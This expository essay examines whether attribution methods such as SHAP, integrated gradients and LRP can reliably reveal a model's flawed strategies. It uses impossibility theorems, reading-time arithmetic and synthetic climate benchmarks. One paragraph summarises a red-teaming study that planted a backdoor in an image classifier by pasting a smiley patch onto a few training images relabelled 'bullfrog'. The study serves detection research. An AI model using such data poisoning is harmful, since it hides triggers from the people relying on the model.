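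A worst-case theorem might not matter much if the bad cases were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues checked how common they are in the family $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Assuming a baseline that averages zero and is fairly spread out, they calculated that the attribution at $x = 1$ differs in sign from the slope for at least 28% of the models.

They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For 20 test examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the effect with what the scores suggested. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance on almost every dataset. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but every method was close to chance on images. The image result is limited evidence against heatmaps because each feature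 was a single pixel, while a person looking at a heatmap hopes to learn about something that covers many pixels, such as a tag or a watermark.

### What the theorem does not rule out

The theorem applies to SHAP and integrated gradients because each method satisfies both completeness and linearity. Later papers have sometimes overstated the result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it shows completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as showing that no attribution method can meet a set of reasonable requirements together.

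Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result about retraining. When features are strongly correlated, two equally good models trained from different random seeds can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then reflect each model, stay the same across retraining and also put every feature in order. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models and reporting ties. This makes the ranking stable, but it describes the group of models rather than the single model a hospital uses.

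Bilodeau's theorem also leaves room for knowledge about the model. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour exactly. Limiting how steep the model can be doesn't help, because the proof still works with gentle slopes. Limiting how much it can bend does. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that for a smooth model, any method that is complete, linear in the usual sense and gives zero to features the model never uses must return

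$$\phi(x, f) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - x') + \text{remainder},$$

where $x'$ is the baseline and $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature. If the method also responds in a controlled way to small changes in the model, the remainder is at most proportional to the number of features times the model's greatest curvature. For $g$ at $x = 1$, the first term is $-1$ and the remainder is 2, which gives the misleading score of 1. A model with little curvature couldn't produce such a large remainder. With thousands of pixels, however, the bound permits a large remainder even when the curvature is modest.

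Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to more methods in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026. They imagine someone who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. The model's output on one input rules out part of the class, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it narrows down the outputs the model could give on a random sample of other inputs. This is a low bar, since learning something about a tiny region would be enough.

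For differentiable functions in general, the gradient at one input isn't informative about how the function treats other inputs. Given any sample of other inputs, one can change a function right next to the explained input to give it the required gradient, without changing its output anywhere in the sample. SHAP explanations are also uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Both methods become informative when the class of possible models is simple enough, for example when trees have a fixed maximum depth or when gradients can't change too quickly. Some explanations are informative even for complex models. One is the closest input that gets a different answer, because every closer input must get the same answer as the explained input. However, practical software rarely guarantees that it has found the closest one.

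### Would more explanations help?

The negative results of Günther and colleagues still hold for any finite number of explanations. If the class of models is flexible enough, a thousand SHAP explanations rule out no more possible outputs on other inputs than the thousand predictions alone do.

This result concerns only what a person can exclude with certainty, an extremely strict standard, so it does not by itself rule out using explanations to search for failure modes. Ordinary testing fails the same standard, since a tree of unlimited depth can match a million known outputs and still give any output on the next input. People trust test results because they sample inputs at random and accept a small chance of being wrong. Günther and colleagues prove their results only for tabular data and leave a high-probability version of their theory to future work. They also say that explanations remain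 useful for exploring data and debugging, which are closer to searching for failures than proving their absence is.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives a positive result about combining explanations. It examines the common practice of averaging the sizes of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and dropping the feature if the average is small. It first constructs a model for which this practice fails. The model's data lie on a ring, and one feature's SHAP value is 0 everywhere on the ring even though the output there clearly depends on that feature. This happens because SHAP also runs the model on combinations of feature values that never occur in the data, and the model's outputs on those combinations can cancel the feature's effect.

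Shuffling each column of the data table independently before computing the scores fixes this, because the unusual combinations then get explanations too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every such combination, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature anywhere among them. They also proved a version for features whose average SHAP value is small but not zero. The model's owner could use these results to rule out reliance on a suspicious column, such as a hospital code, across the whole model. A large average would show only that the model uses the code somewhere, without describing a failure. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph would mostly produce noise.

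### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues discuss is to define the question precisely and then run the model on the inputs it concerns. To find out whether a model responds to a group of $p$ features, they draw $n$ random changes to those features, each change at most $\delta$, and check whether the output ever rises above its starting level. If the model truly ignores the features, this test never raises a false alarm. If the output rises by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere in the range, and never changes faster than $L$ times the change in the input, they put the chance of detecting it at

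$$1 - \left(1 - \left(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^p\right)^n.$$

Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a watermark of 10 pixels, with $L = 1$, changes of up to 5% and an effect of 1% on the output. The bracket $2\varepsilon/L\delta$ is then 0.4, and a 90% chance of detection takes about 22,000 runs of the model, which they round to 20,000. By the same formula, a watermark of 20 pixels would need about 210 million runs. They also prove that no way of choosing the queries avoids this exponential growth in the worst case, because the sensitive region may be one small corner of the space.

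The search takes so much computation because it covers every combination of changes. Someone who already suspects that the hospital tag affects the model's output can paste it onto each film and rerun the model, which takes a thousand extra runs for a thousand films. A heatmap may have prompted the suspicion, as with the horse tag, and the theorem doesn't apply to that use of heatmaps.

Outsiders usually can't choose which inputs to run a model on. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) studied an auditor who sees only a random collection of inputs, each with the model's output and a local explanation. The explanation is a simple rule that should match the model within some region around the input. To check it, the auditor needs several inputs that fall inside the same region. With many features, these regions often contain an exponentially small share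 of the data, so the auditor would need an impractical number of inputs. SHAP is outside this analysis because its scores don't define a region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor in this position needs more access to the model.

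## How many explanations would a person have to read?

Suppose every attribution map were perfectly faithful, and nobody used one to draw conclusions about any other input. A person could still survey a whole model by drawing inputs at random and reading the map for each. The number of maps they would have to read depends mostly on how rare the model's strategies are.

Let $p$ be the share of inputs whose maps show a certain strategy, and let $s$ be the probability that the reader recognises the strategy on seeing such a map. One random map exposes the strategy with probability $ps$. If the draws are independent, all $n$ maps fail to expose it with probability $(1-ps)^n$, so the chance of catching it at least once is

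$$1 - (1 - ps)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, $n$ has to be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln(1 - ps)$, which is close to $3/(ps)$ when $ps$ is small.

| Share of inputs, $p$ | Maps needed if $s = 1$ | Reading time for $s = 1$ | Maps needed if $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 7 minutes | 29 |
| 1% | 299 | 2.5 hours | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 25 hours | 5,990 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 250 hours | 59,914 |

These illustrative calculations assume 30 seconds per map. The first row fits the horse pictures, about a fifth of which carried the source tag. Someone who read 14 random maps of horses would probably see it. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that in the extreme case a single test image is enough to expose a classifier's focus on the tag, which is true when the signal is this common. Finding a strategy that affects one input in a thousand takes about three working days.

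The 30-second figure can be compared with how long people spent in three experiments. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), people predicted whether a student would drop out of university, saw an AI's prediction, and then decided again. The second decision took 13.2 seconds on average, with a median of 5.9, though these figures include people who got no explanation. Participants in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* took roughly 5 to 8 minutes for 15 images with explanations and 21 without, or 8 to 13 seconds an image. In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), 60 maps took about an hour, including the instructions and a qualification test.

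At 6 seconds a map, the survey for a 0.1% strategy would take 5 hours, and at a minute a map it would take 50 hours. But none of these people were searching for unknown flaws, which probably requires slower reading. Explanations that contain more information also take longer to read. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that ordinary heatmaps did not increase the time people spent on an image, but diagrams showing several explanations of the same image took 70% longer than heatmaps.

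The formula also treats each map as an independent chance to recognise the strategy, so it can overestimate how likely a reader is to find it. Suppose $s$ is 0.5 because only half of all readers know what a hospital tag is. The other half will miss the strategy however many maps they read, so the chance that a randomly chosen reader finds it never rises above 50%.

Something like this happened to Lapuschkin and colleagues. They had also trained a neural network on the photographs with the horse tags, and it had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly by the padding that software added at the borders to make the pictures square. This padding was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. The researchers inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes of object by hand, but didn't notice that the network was using the padding until they used software to cluster the maps.

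### How rare is a real failure?

*Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) gives some real values of $p$. In ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a watermark appears on 43.8% of the pictures of cartons, and a grey frame surrounds 2.8% of the pictures of mountain bikes. Other researchers had already found both of these spurious signals. In a collection of skin-lesion images, coloured patches appear in 1.5% of the pictures of ordinary moles.

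A person would have to read 106 mountain-bike maps for a 95% chance of seeing the frame, assuming the map shows it whenever it is there. But nobody knows in advance that the problem is in the mountain bikes. Reading 106 maps for each of the 1,000 classes would mean reading 106,000, which would take almost 900 hours. A person drawing maps at random from all classes would need no fewer, because the frame affects about 0.003% of all pictures. Even the watermark, which is on nearly half the cartons, would take about 6,800 random maps to find.

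A strategy this rare can still matter, because a network can learn it very thoroughly. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) implanted flaws in an image classifier by tampering with its training data. For one flaw, they pasted a smiley-face patch onto one training image in 3,000 and changed the label to "bullfrog". When they later added the patch to new pictures, the network classified them as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. A person checking training images at random would have to read about 9,000 maps to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one image with the patch.

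Examining a model's components by hand has the same problem as attribution maps. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) write in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that it doesn't scale to large models and datasets.

### When can the reader stop?

So far the reader has been looking for one strategy. Suppose the model has 20, each of which shows in 1% of inputs, and $s$ is 1. After 299 maps, the reader has a 5% chance of having missed any particular one, so on average the list will be one short. The chance of missing at least one of the 20 is no greater than the sum of the 20 separate chances, a rule called the union bound. Keeping that sum below 5% requires

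$$20 \times 0.99^n \le 0.05,$$

which gives $n = 597$.

This is only twice as many maps as for a single strategy, and a hundred strategies that each appear in 1% of inputs would need 757. The number of strategies therefore matters much less than how rare the rarest one is. If one of the 20 appeared in 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%, the reader would need at least 2,995 maps to be 95% sure of catching that one alone.

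Both calculations start from facts the reader doesn't have, such as the number of strategies (20) or the minimum share of inputs that each affects (1%). However many maps the reader examines, there could be another strategy ten times rarer than any the survey was likely to catch. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a person who doesn't know whether the data contain a spurious signal, or how common it is, would have to examine a large number of heatmaps before concluding that the model had learned no invalid strategies.

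The reader can choose a threshold instead. If a strategy appears in at least 1% of inputs and the reader would always recognise it, 299 random maps have at least a 95% chance of exposing it. A reader who finds nothing in 299 maps has good evidence against any particular strategy that common. Whether this is good enough depends on the use, since 1% is 10,000 radiographs a year for a hospital system that processes a million.

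A reader can also estimate how often the model uses strategies they haven't seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate of this share is the number of strategies seen exactly once divided by the number of maps read. If a reader has gone through 600 maps and listed 12 strategies, 3 of which appeared only once, the estimate is $3/600$, so about 0.5% of inputs involve strategies that aren't on the list. This assumes that each map shows one main strategy and that the reader sorts them consistently.

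This estimate is useful, but it isn't quite a stopping rule for someone who wants to find all the failures. The missing 0.5% could be one strategy or fifty of 0.01% each, and the estimate doesn't distinguish a harmless strategy from one that makes the model overlook cancer. It also applies only to the kind of data the reader sampled.

### When the data don't contain the failure

If a failure never occurs in the reader's data, $p$ is 0 and the chance of finding it is 0 for every $n$. This can easily happen to an organisation that downloads a model and has no access to its training data.

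Linhardt and colleagues built several such cases. In one, they trained a network on handwritten digits after putting a three-pixel mark in the corner of 70% of the images of the digit 8. They gave the imagined user a smaller set of images without marks. On these images the network was accurate and its explanations looked right, because there was no mark to highlight. When the researchers added the mark to every test image, the network lost about 30% of its accuracy. The user couldn't have predicted this drop without images that contained the mark.

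Casper and colleagues make the same point about every explanation tool that relies on a dataset, since such a tool can only show how the model treats features in that dataset. They think this partly explains why these tools have found comparatively few previously unknown bugs. Their alternative is software that constructs inputs from scratch to trigger a chosen output.

Linhardt and colleagues propose instead to weaken the failure without finding it. Their method looks at how strongly each neuron $i$ responds to the user's clean data, and multiplies its activation $a_i$ by

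$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda},$$

where the average runs over the clean data and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the treatment. A neuron that responds strongly to the clean data keeps almost all its influence. One that stays silent, as a detector for the corner mark would, drops to zero.

This worked well on the digits. On the skin lesions, a refined version of the method raised accuracy on images with coloured patches by more than 10 percentage points, but some reliance on the patches remained. On the mountain bikes, where the frame had only a small effect to begin with, none of the methods tested improved accuracy on framed pictures. The treatment can also remove valid strategies that are rare in the clean data. Even when it succeeds, the user never learns what the failure was, so it is a precaution rather than a way to complete the list.

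### Why not read only the errors?

The arithmetic above applies to maps read at random, but a sensible person would start with the inputs that the model gets wrong, or with unusual ones.

Opening only the maps for the model's errors makes failures that cause visible errors much easier to find. Suppose a model errs on 5% of inputs and a tenth of those errors come from one failure. The failure affects 0.5% of all inputs, so catching it at $s = 1$ takes 598 maps chosen at random from all inputs, but only 29 chosen from the errors. Errors can also reveal a spurious signal when it appears without the object. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (2020) shows examples in which a classifier wrongly detected an object for this reason.

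Even here, a large system can produce more errors than anyone can read. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) describes a company that wanted to know what the false positives of its video models had in common. Its staff could judge a sequence of heatmaps for one video, but they struggled to do the same across many videos, with 100 million frames in all. At 30 seconds per frame, reading them all would take 95 years without a break. Errors can also be hard to explain even with a map. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, maps from all six attribution methods failed to help in the experiment on a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

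The more serious objection is that reading only the model's errors misses inputs on which the model is right for a bad reason. A list of the horse classifier's errors would have left out the tagged horses. Choosing the cases the model is least sure of doesn't solve this. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* argues that predictions based on a spurious signal are likely to be confident. Choosing unusual inputs may also miss these cases, since tags were common among the horse pictures.

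Test data often make this worse because they usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same spurious signals. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) notes that models that rely on these signals can therefore pass cross-validation, the standard practice of testing a model on held-out parts of its dataset.

In one example, Delzer and Bender trained a network to find breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals, whose equipment gave the images slightly different colours. They selected the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. The network classified all 800 training images correctly, so there were no errors to examine, and it got 198 of the 200 validation images right. But on a test set with equal numbers of healthy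 and cancerous images from each hospital, its accuracy was 55.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

The two validation errors contained a clue. The accuracy figures for each group imply that both images showed the same diagnosis and came from the hospital that rarely supplied images of it. A very attentive reader might have noticed their colour, but a heatmap would have helped little because the colour covers the whole image. Most of the evidence was in the 198 images that the network got right.

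People may also read the maps of correct predictions less carefully. In the experiment on university students, Spillner and colleagues found that people took a little over half as long to make their final decision when the AI agreed with their first choice as when it disagreed. The researchers also hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer in one of the explanations. It appeared in the easiest case in the set, where the AI agreed with every participant who was shown it, and 87% of them missed it.

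## How accurate are attribution maps when the right answer is known?

The reading times above assume that every map correctly shows what the model used. On a real network, researchers can't check this directly. The network may have used something other than a cat's ears, even if a heatmap that highlights them looks sensible. Researchers can compare methods by deleting the pixels each one highlights and measuring how far the output falls, but even the method that ranks best could be very inaccurate.

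In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) invented a task with a known answer so that they could check attribution maps against it.

### A synthetic ocean

The task imitates a common problem in climate science, which is to predict one region's climate from a map of sea surface temperatures around the world. Mamalakis and colleagues chose a function that adds up a separate contribution from each of $d$ grid cells:

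$$F(x) = C_1(x_1) + C_2(x_2) + \cdots + C_d(x_d).$$

Mathematicians call such a function additively separable. Each input $x_i$ is an anomaly, the difference between a cell's temperature and its seasonal normal, and each $C_i$ is zero when the anomaly is zero. Cell $i$ therefore contributes exactly $C_i(x_i)$ relative to a baseline of zero anomalies, regardless of the other cells' values. The radiograph classifier had no unique answer because its two features interacted, and reasonable methods gave the tag values from 0.8 to 1.

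Each $C_i$ is a line with five bends. The slopes are random but similar in neighbouring cells, so warming in one part of an ocean might raise the output up to a point and then lower it. The researchers generated a million maps of 458 ocean cells, with correlations between cells copied from real observations. They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps. On the other 100,000, its predictions had an $R^2$ of just over 0.99. A linear regression reached only 0.65, so the task was far from linear.

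They then explained the network's output on all 100,000 test maps and calculated how well each attribution map correlated with the true contributions. The correlation averaged about 0.8 for input times gradient, integrated gradients, the standard version of LRP, and occlusion, which sets one cell at a time to zero and records how much the output changes. It averaged about 0 for the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it.

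The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, which is how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Sensitivity can even have the opposite sign from a contribution, as it did for the function $3x - 2x^2$ at $x = 1$.

What about the gap between 0.8 and 1? It would be natural to blame the attribution methods, but for two of them this can't be right. If we apply integrated gradients to $F$ itself, with a baseline of zero, we get

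$$x_i \int_0^1 C_i'(\alpha x_i)\, d\alpha = C_i(x_i),$$

which is the correct answer. Occlusion is exact on $F$ too. Apart from small numerical errors, the whole shortfall for these two methods must come from the network, which computes something slightly different from $F$. The linear regression makes the same point. Input times gradient is exactly right about a linear model, yet its maps of the regression had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth, because the regression was a poor copy of $F$.

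So the benchmark probably understates how faithful the best methods were to this network. It is also an easy test for them, because $F$ has no interactions, which would force attribution methods to make debatable choices. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that a function of this form may not represent more complex physical problems.

One variant of LRP did badly for a reason that has nothing to do with the network's fit. It passes scores backwards using only the positive contributions, $z_{ij}^+$:

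$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+}\, R_j.$$

The fraction is never negative, so every cell gets a score of the same sign as the output, or zero. In one example, the map marked the whole Atlantic as raising the prediction when it was lowering it. When the researchers applied the same rule to a linear model, the rule left out the negative contributors instead of mislabelling them. This suggests mislabelling gets more likely as models become more complex. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) advises climate scientists to avoid the rule for predictions that can be positive or negative.

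### Circles, squares and atmospheric rivers

Most image models are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across the picture. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, tested twelve explanation methods on such networks. They first trained a network to decide whether circular or square frames covered more area in pictures of 65 by 65 pixels. The network was right on just over 99% of 50,000 test pictures. The true map gave each pixel of a square frame +1, each pixel of a circular frame −1 and every other pixel 0, so the values add up to the difference in area.

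The table combines the results with those from the synthetic ocean. The figures for the frames come from a few example pictures, but the researchers report a similar order across many pictures.

| Method | Correlation with truth, ocean | Correlation with truth, frames | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable | Measures sensitivity; noisy in deep networks |
| Input times gradient; standard LRP | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Noisy in deep networks; scores every zero input as zero |
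| Integrated gradients | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Noisy in deep networks |
| Deep SHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP | not tested | 0.5 to 0.6 | Noisy in deep networks |
| Positive-only LRP | wrong signs | 0.1 to 0.2 | Mixes evidence for and against; scores every zero input as zero |
| PatternAttribution | not tested | 0.4 | Mixes evidence for and against |
| Composite LRP | not tested | 0.8 to 0.9 | Scores every zero input as zero |
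| Composite LRP with a flat lowest layer | not tested | 0.7 | Coarse |

The noise comes from gradient shattering, in which the gradients at neighbouring pixels become less related as networks get deeper, until the map looks like static. Composite LRP reduces the noise by using the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers, and keeps the signs by using the standard rule in the layers after them. The flat version also spreads each score evenly over the pixels that feed the lowest layer.

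The researchers demonstrated the problem with zeros by subtracting 1 from every pixel and adjusting the network so that all its outputs stayed the same. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Input times gradient, integrated gradients with a blank baseline, and most versions of LRP highlighted only the outlines of the frames and gave their interiors a score of zero. A climate scientist who switched units from kelvin to degrees Celsius could likewise get a different explanation for the same decision.

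The true map for the frames is less certain than the one for the ocean, because a pixel belongs to a square only because of the pixels around it. A network could recognise squares by their corners and estimate their size from the distance between the corners. A faithful map of that network would highlight the corners, so it would match the assumed true map less well than a map that filled in the whole frame. This might inflate the scores of methods that produce smooth maps, such as composite LRP.

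For a more realistic test, Mamalakis and colleagues used ClimateNet, a collection of simulated weather in which experts have marked atmospheric rivers (long, narrow bands of water vapour). They cut each of 456 simulated days into six pieces and trained a network to say whether a piece contained no rivers, one, or at least two, which it did with 62% accuracy. This test has no true attribution map to compare against, and the experts' markings can't serve as one because the network may use information from outside the rivers.

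The main example was a piece with two rivers, which the network classified correctly. This network was almost twice as deep as the one for the frames, and the maps from the gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and standard LRP were too noisy to interpret. Composite LRP and Deep SHAP highlighted winds associated with the rivers. Mamalakis and colleagues concluded that the network had used those winds to reach its answer, and that this may make the network more trustworthy.

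That is a fair reading of one correct prediction. But the network was wrong on 38% of the test pieces, and an attribution map of a correct prediction doesn't explain those errors.

### Warmer than what?

Even a perfect method needs a baseline, and different baselines can produce very different maps of the same prediction. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, showed this with a small network that takes a map of one simulated year's temperatures as input. The network estimates what the global average would be without natural fluctuations such as El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. For the year 2022 in one simulation, it estimated 15.4°C, which was almost exactly right. The researchers explained this estimate using four different baselines.

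| Baseline | Network's output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Main regions highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the band from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
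| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With a zero baseline, the question is why the planet isn't at freezing point, and the answer is mostly the heat stored at low latitudes. Switching to the 1850–1880 baseline changes the question to why 2022 was warmer than the nineteenth century. The Himalayas matter a lot for this second question, though they hardly matter for the first.

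In an invented example, a linear model outputs half the temperature of the tropics plus half the temperature of the mountains. Region $i$, with weight $w_i$ and temperature $x_i$, contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ relative to a baseline temperature $x'_i$. If the tropics are at 26°C and the mountains at 4°C, the output is 15°C. Against a baseline of 0°C, the tropics contribute 13°C and the mountains 2°C. Against a past climate with the tropics at 25.6°C and the mountains at 2.4°C, the tropics contribute 0.2°C and the mountains 0.8°C. Both maps are completely faithful to the model, but they put the regions in opposite orders.

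Mamalakis and colleagues see this as useful as well as risky. The simulated year 2025 had a strong El Niño-type pattern in the tropical Pacific, yet the comparison with 2025 didn't highlight that area. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore El Niño, as it should. Someone searching for failures could likewise choose a baseline that differs from the input in a feature they suspect the network misuses, but they would need to have such a feature in mind first.

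Users often don't know which baseline they have chosen, and this can mislead them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that methods without an explicit baseline still have an implicit one, which for input times gradient is an input of zeros. In the four comparisons, integrated gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same baseline. A researcher who ran them with different baselines would have seen different maps and might have thought the methods disagreed, when they were being used to answer different questions.

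For classification, Mamalakis and colleagues think one uninformative baseline should be enough, because the classes already supply the alternatives. This seems too optimistic when the goal is to find failures. The radiograph example used an uninformative baseline, with no tag and no disease, but the tag still scored zero on every untagged film.

### When the inputs are correlated

In the synthetic ocean, a network can be 99% right about the output and still differ greatly from $F$ in how it gets there. *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience* (Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues, 2025) investigates a likely cause, the correlation between input features. Neighbouring patches of sea have similar temperatures, so a network can often use one patch in place of another without losing accuracy.

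They rebuilt the benchmark with nine levels of correlation between cells and four sizes of training set, from a thousand maps to a million. For each combination they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 360 in all. They expected stronger correlations to lower the average match between the attribution maps and the truth, but this didn't happen. With a thousand training maps, the average rose at first, probably because the task became easier. But the spread grew, with some attribution maps matching the truth closely and others hardly at all, even when the networks predicted well. With a million training maps, the problem mostly disappeared.

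Was the fault in the explanations or in the networks? Two checks pointed to the networks. Krell and colleagues set random groups of 50 cells to zero and compared the change in the output with the sum of the cells' scores. This measure of faithfulness didn't deteriorate as the correlations grew. They also ran SHAP on blocks of cells and compared the results with the sums of the single-cell scores. Correlations that misled SHAP should have made the two differ, but they were nearly identical. The networks had learned different functions, and the maps were reporting this more or less correctly. (LIME's maps had practically no agreement with the truth, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.)

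This is bad news for a scientist who wants to learn about the ocean, but fairly good news for someone who wants to know how one particular network can fail, because they need a map that is faithful to that network, however oddly it behaves. The failures they find may not carry over to the next version, though, even if it has the same design and training data.

The scale of the map also matters. Agreement with the truth rose substantially when Krell and colleagues used two-by-two blocks of cells, because much of the variation was between immediate neighbours. But grouping doesn't always help. In an earlier study of a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and others found that grouping the inputs at different scales could lead to "completely opposite descriptions of model behavior".

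Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, studied correlated inputs from another direction and reached a much harsher verdict. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy pictures, trained three kinds of model to tell them apart, and tested sixteen attribution methods. One of their measures was the share of the total score that fell on the pixels of the shapes:

$$\text{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{shapes}} s_i}{\sum_i s_i}.$$

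Any attribution outside the shapes counted as a false positive. Methods generally did worse when the background noise was smooth, so that neighbouring pixels resembled each other. In some of these settings, nearly all the methods did worse than a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the model. Clark and colleagues warn that the shapes were unusually conspicuous in one of the settings where this happened.

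But many of these false positives may not be errors. Suppose one pixel contains the signal plus some noise, $x_1 = y + n$, and another contains only the noise, $x_2 = n$. The second pixel has no statistical association with $y$, but a good model will use it because $x_1 - x_2 = y$. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable. In a photograph, a patch of background can be a suppressor because it reveals the lighting. A map that is faithful to the model has to give $x_2$ a nonzero score. Clark and colleagues count that score as a false positive because they define importance by the data and require an important feature to be associated with the correct answer.

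Their definition suits a doctor who wants to know which parts of a scan relate to a disease, but not a search for failures. If something disturbs the second pixel in use, such as a change in lighting that doesn't affect the object, the model's output will be wrong. Someone searching for failures therefore needs to see that the model relies on $x_2$. The edge detector's success is still a useful warning that a map can look right, and even score well, without containing any information about the model.

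### Scoring methods without a true map

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, doubt that an exact ground truth exists for real networks. It would take perfect knowledge of how the model handles information, or a model engineered for the purpose. They instead scored methods on five properties, using networks that guess the decade from a map of annual temperatures:

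- robustness: a tiny change in the input should change the map only slightly
- faithfulness: altering the highest-scoring cells should change the prediction
- complexity: a few cells should hold most of the score
- localisation: the high scores should fall in a region that experts expect to matter
- randomisation: the map should change if someone scrambles the network's weights or asks about a different class

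The researchers rescaled each score so that a random map gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. No method scored best on every test. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and standard LRP were the most faithful on the simpler of two networks, with scores up to about 0.6. Gradient-based measures of sensitivity were less faithful but did better on the test that scrambled the network's weights.

On the convolutional network, composite LRP and Deep SHAP were less faithful than the other leading methods, although Mamalakis and colleagues had singled out both as relatively good choices for such networks. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, because the tasks and networks were different. The new result fits the suspicion that the test with pictures of frames gave smooth maps higher scores. A method's high rank on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will be faithful on another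 network.

Localisation measures whether a map highlights the expected region, so it is a poor guide when looking for unexpected strategies. Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic as the expected region, and every method scored low. They suggest that they may have picked the wrong region or that the network may not have learned to use it. A low score could therefore mean either a bad map or a good map of an unexpected strategy. The heatmap that exposed the horse tags would have failed this test because it highlighted the corner instead of the horse.

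### When the maps conflict

Practitioners have to deal with these differences without a benchmark. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they often find the results in conflict. They cared most about which features ranked highest, in what order, and with what sign. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against refusal.

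Krishna and colleagues measured how much six common methods disagree. For a network that sorts news stories by topic, they compared the top 11 words in each explanation. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten had the same rank in both. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well about large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and the smoothed gradient, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

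Some of this apparent disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. The smoothed gradient measures sensitivity and integrated gradients measures contributions, so their results needn't match, as the synthetic ocean showed. But users may not know this. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations of a model that predicts COMPAS scores, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. When one of the conflicting explanations came from SHAP, people chose it about two-thirds of the time.

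*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a different remedy, which is to train the model so that its explanations agree more, with a setting that controls how much. This would spare users some confusion, but it changes the model they wanted to explain, and explanations can agree without being accurate. In ReLU networks, for example, input times gradient and standard LRP give identical maps, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right. Both would score an input as unimportant if its value is zero, even when that zero matters to the model's output.

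### From errors in one map to errors in a survey

All of these experiments test single maps, and some methods did well. Mamalakis and colleagues don't claim in any of the three papers that attribution maps can, or can't, reveal every strategy a model has. They write about a network's "decision-making strategy" and warn that without objective tests researchers may cherry-pick the samples that suit them. They also recommend a "holistic approach", by which they mean applying many methods to a prediction rather than covering all the inputs on which a model might fail.

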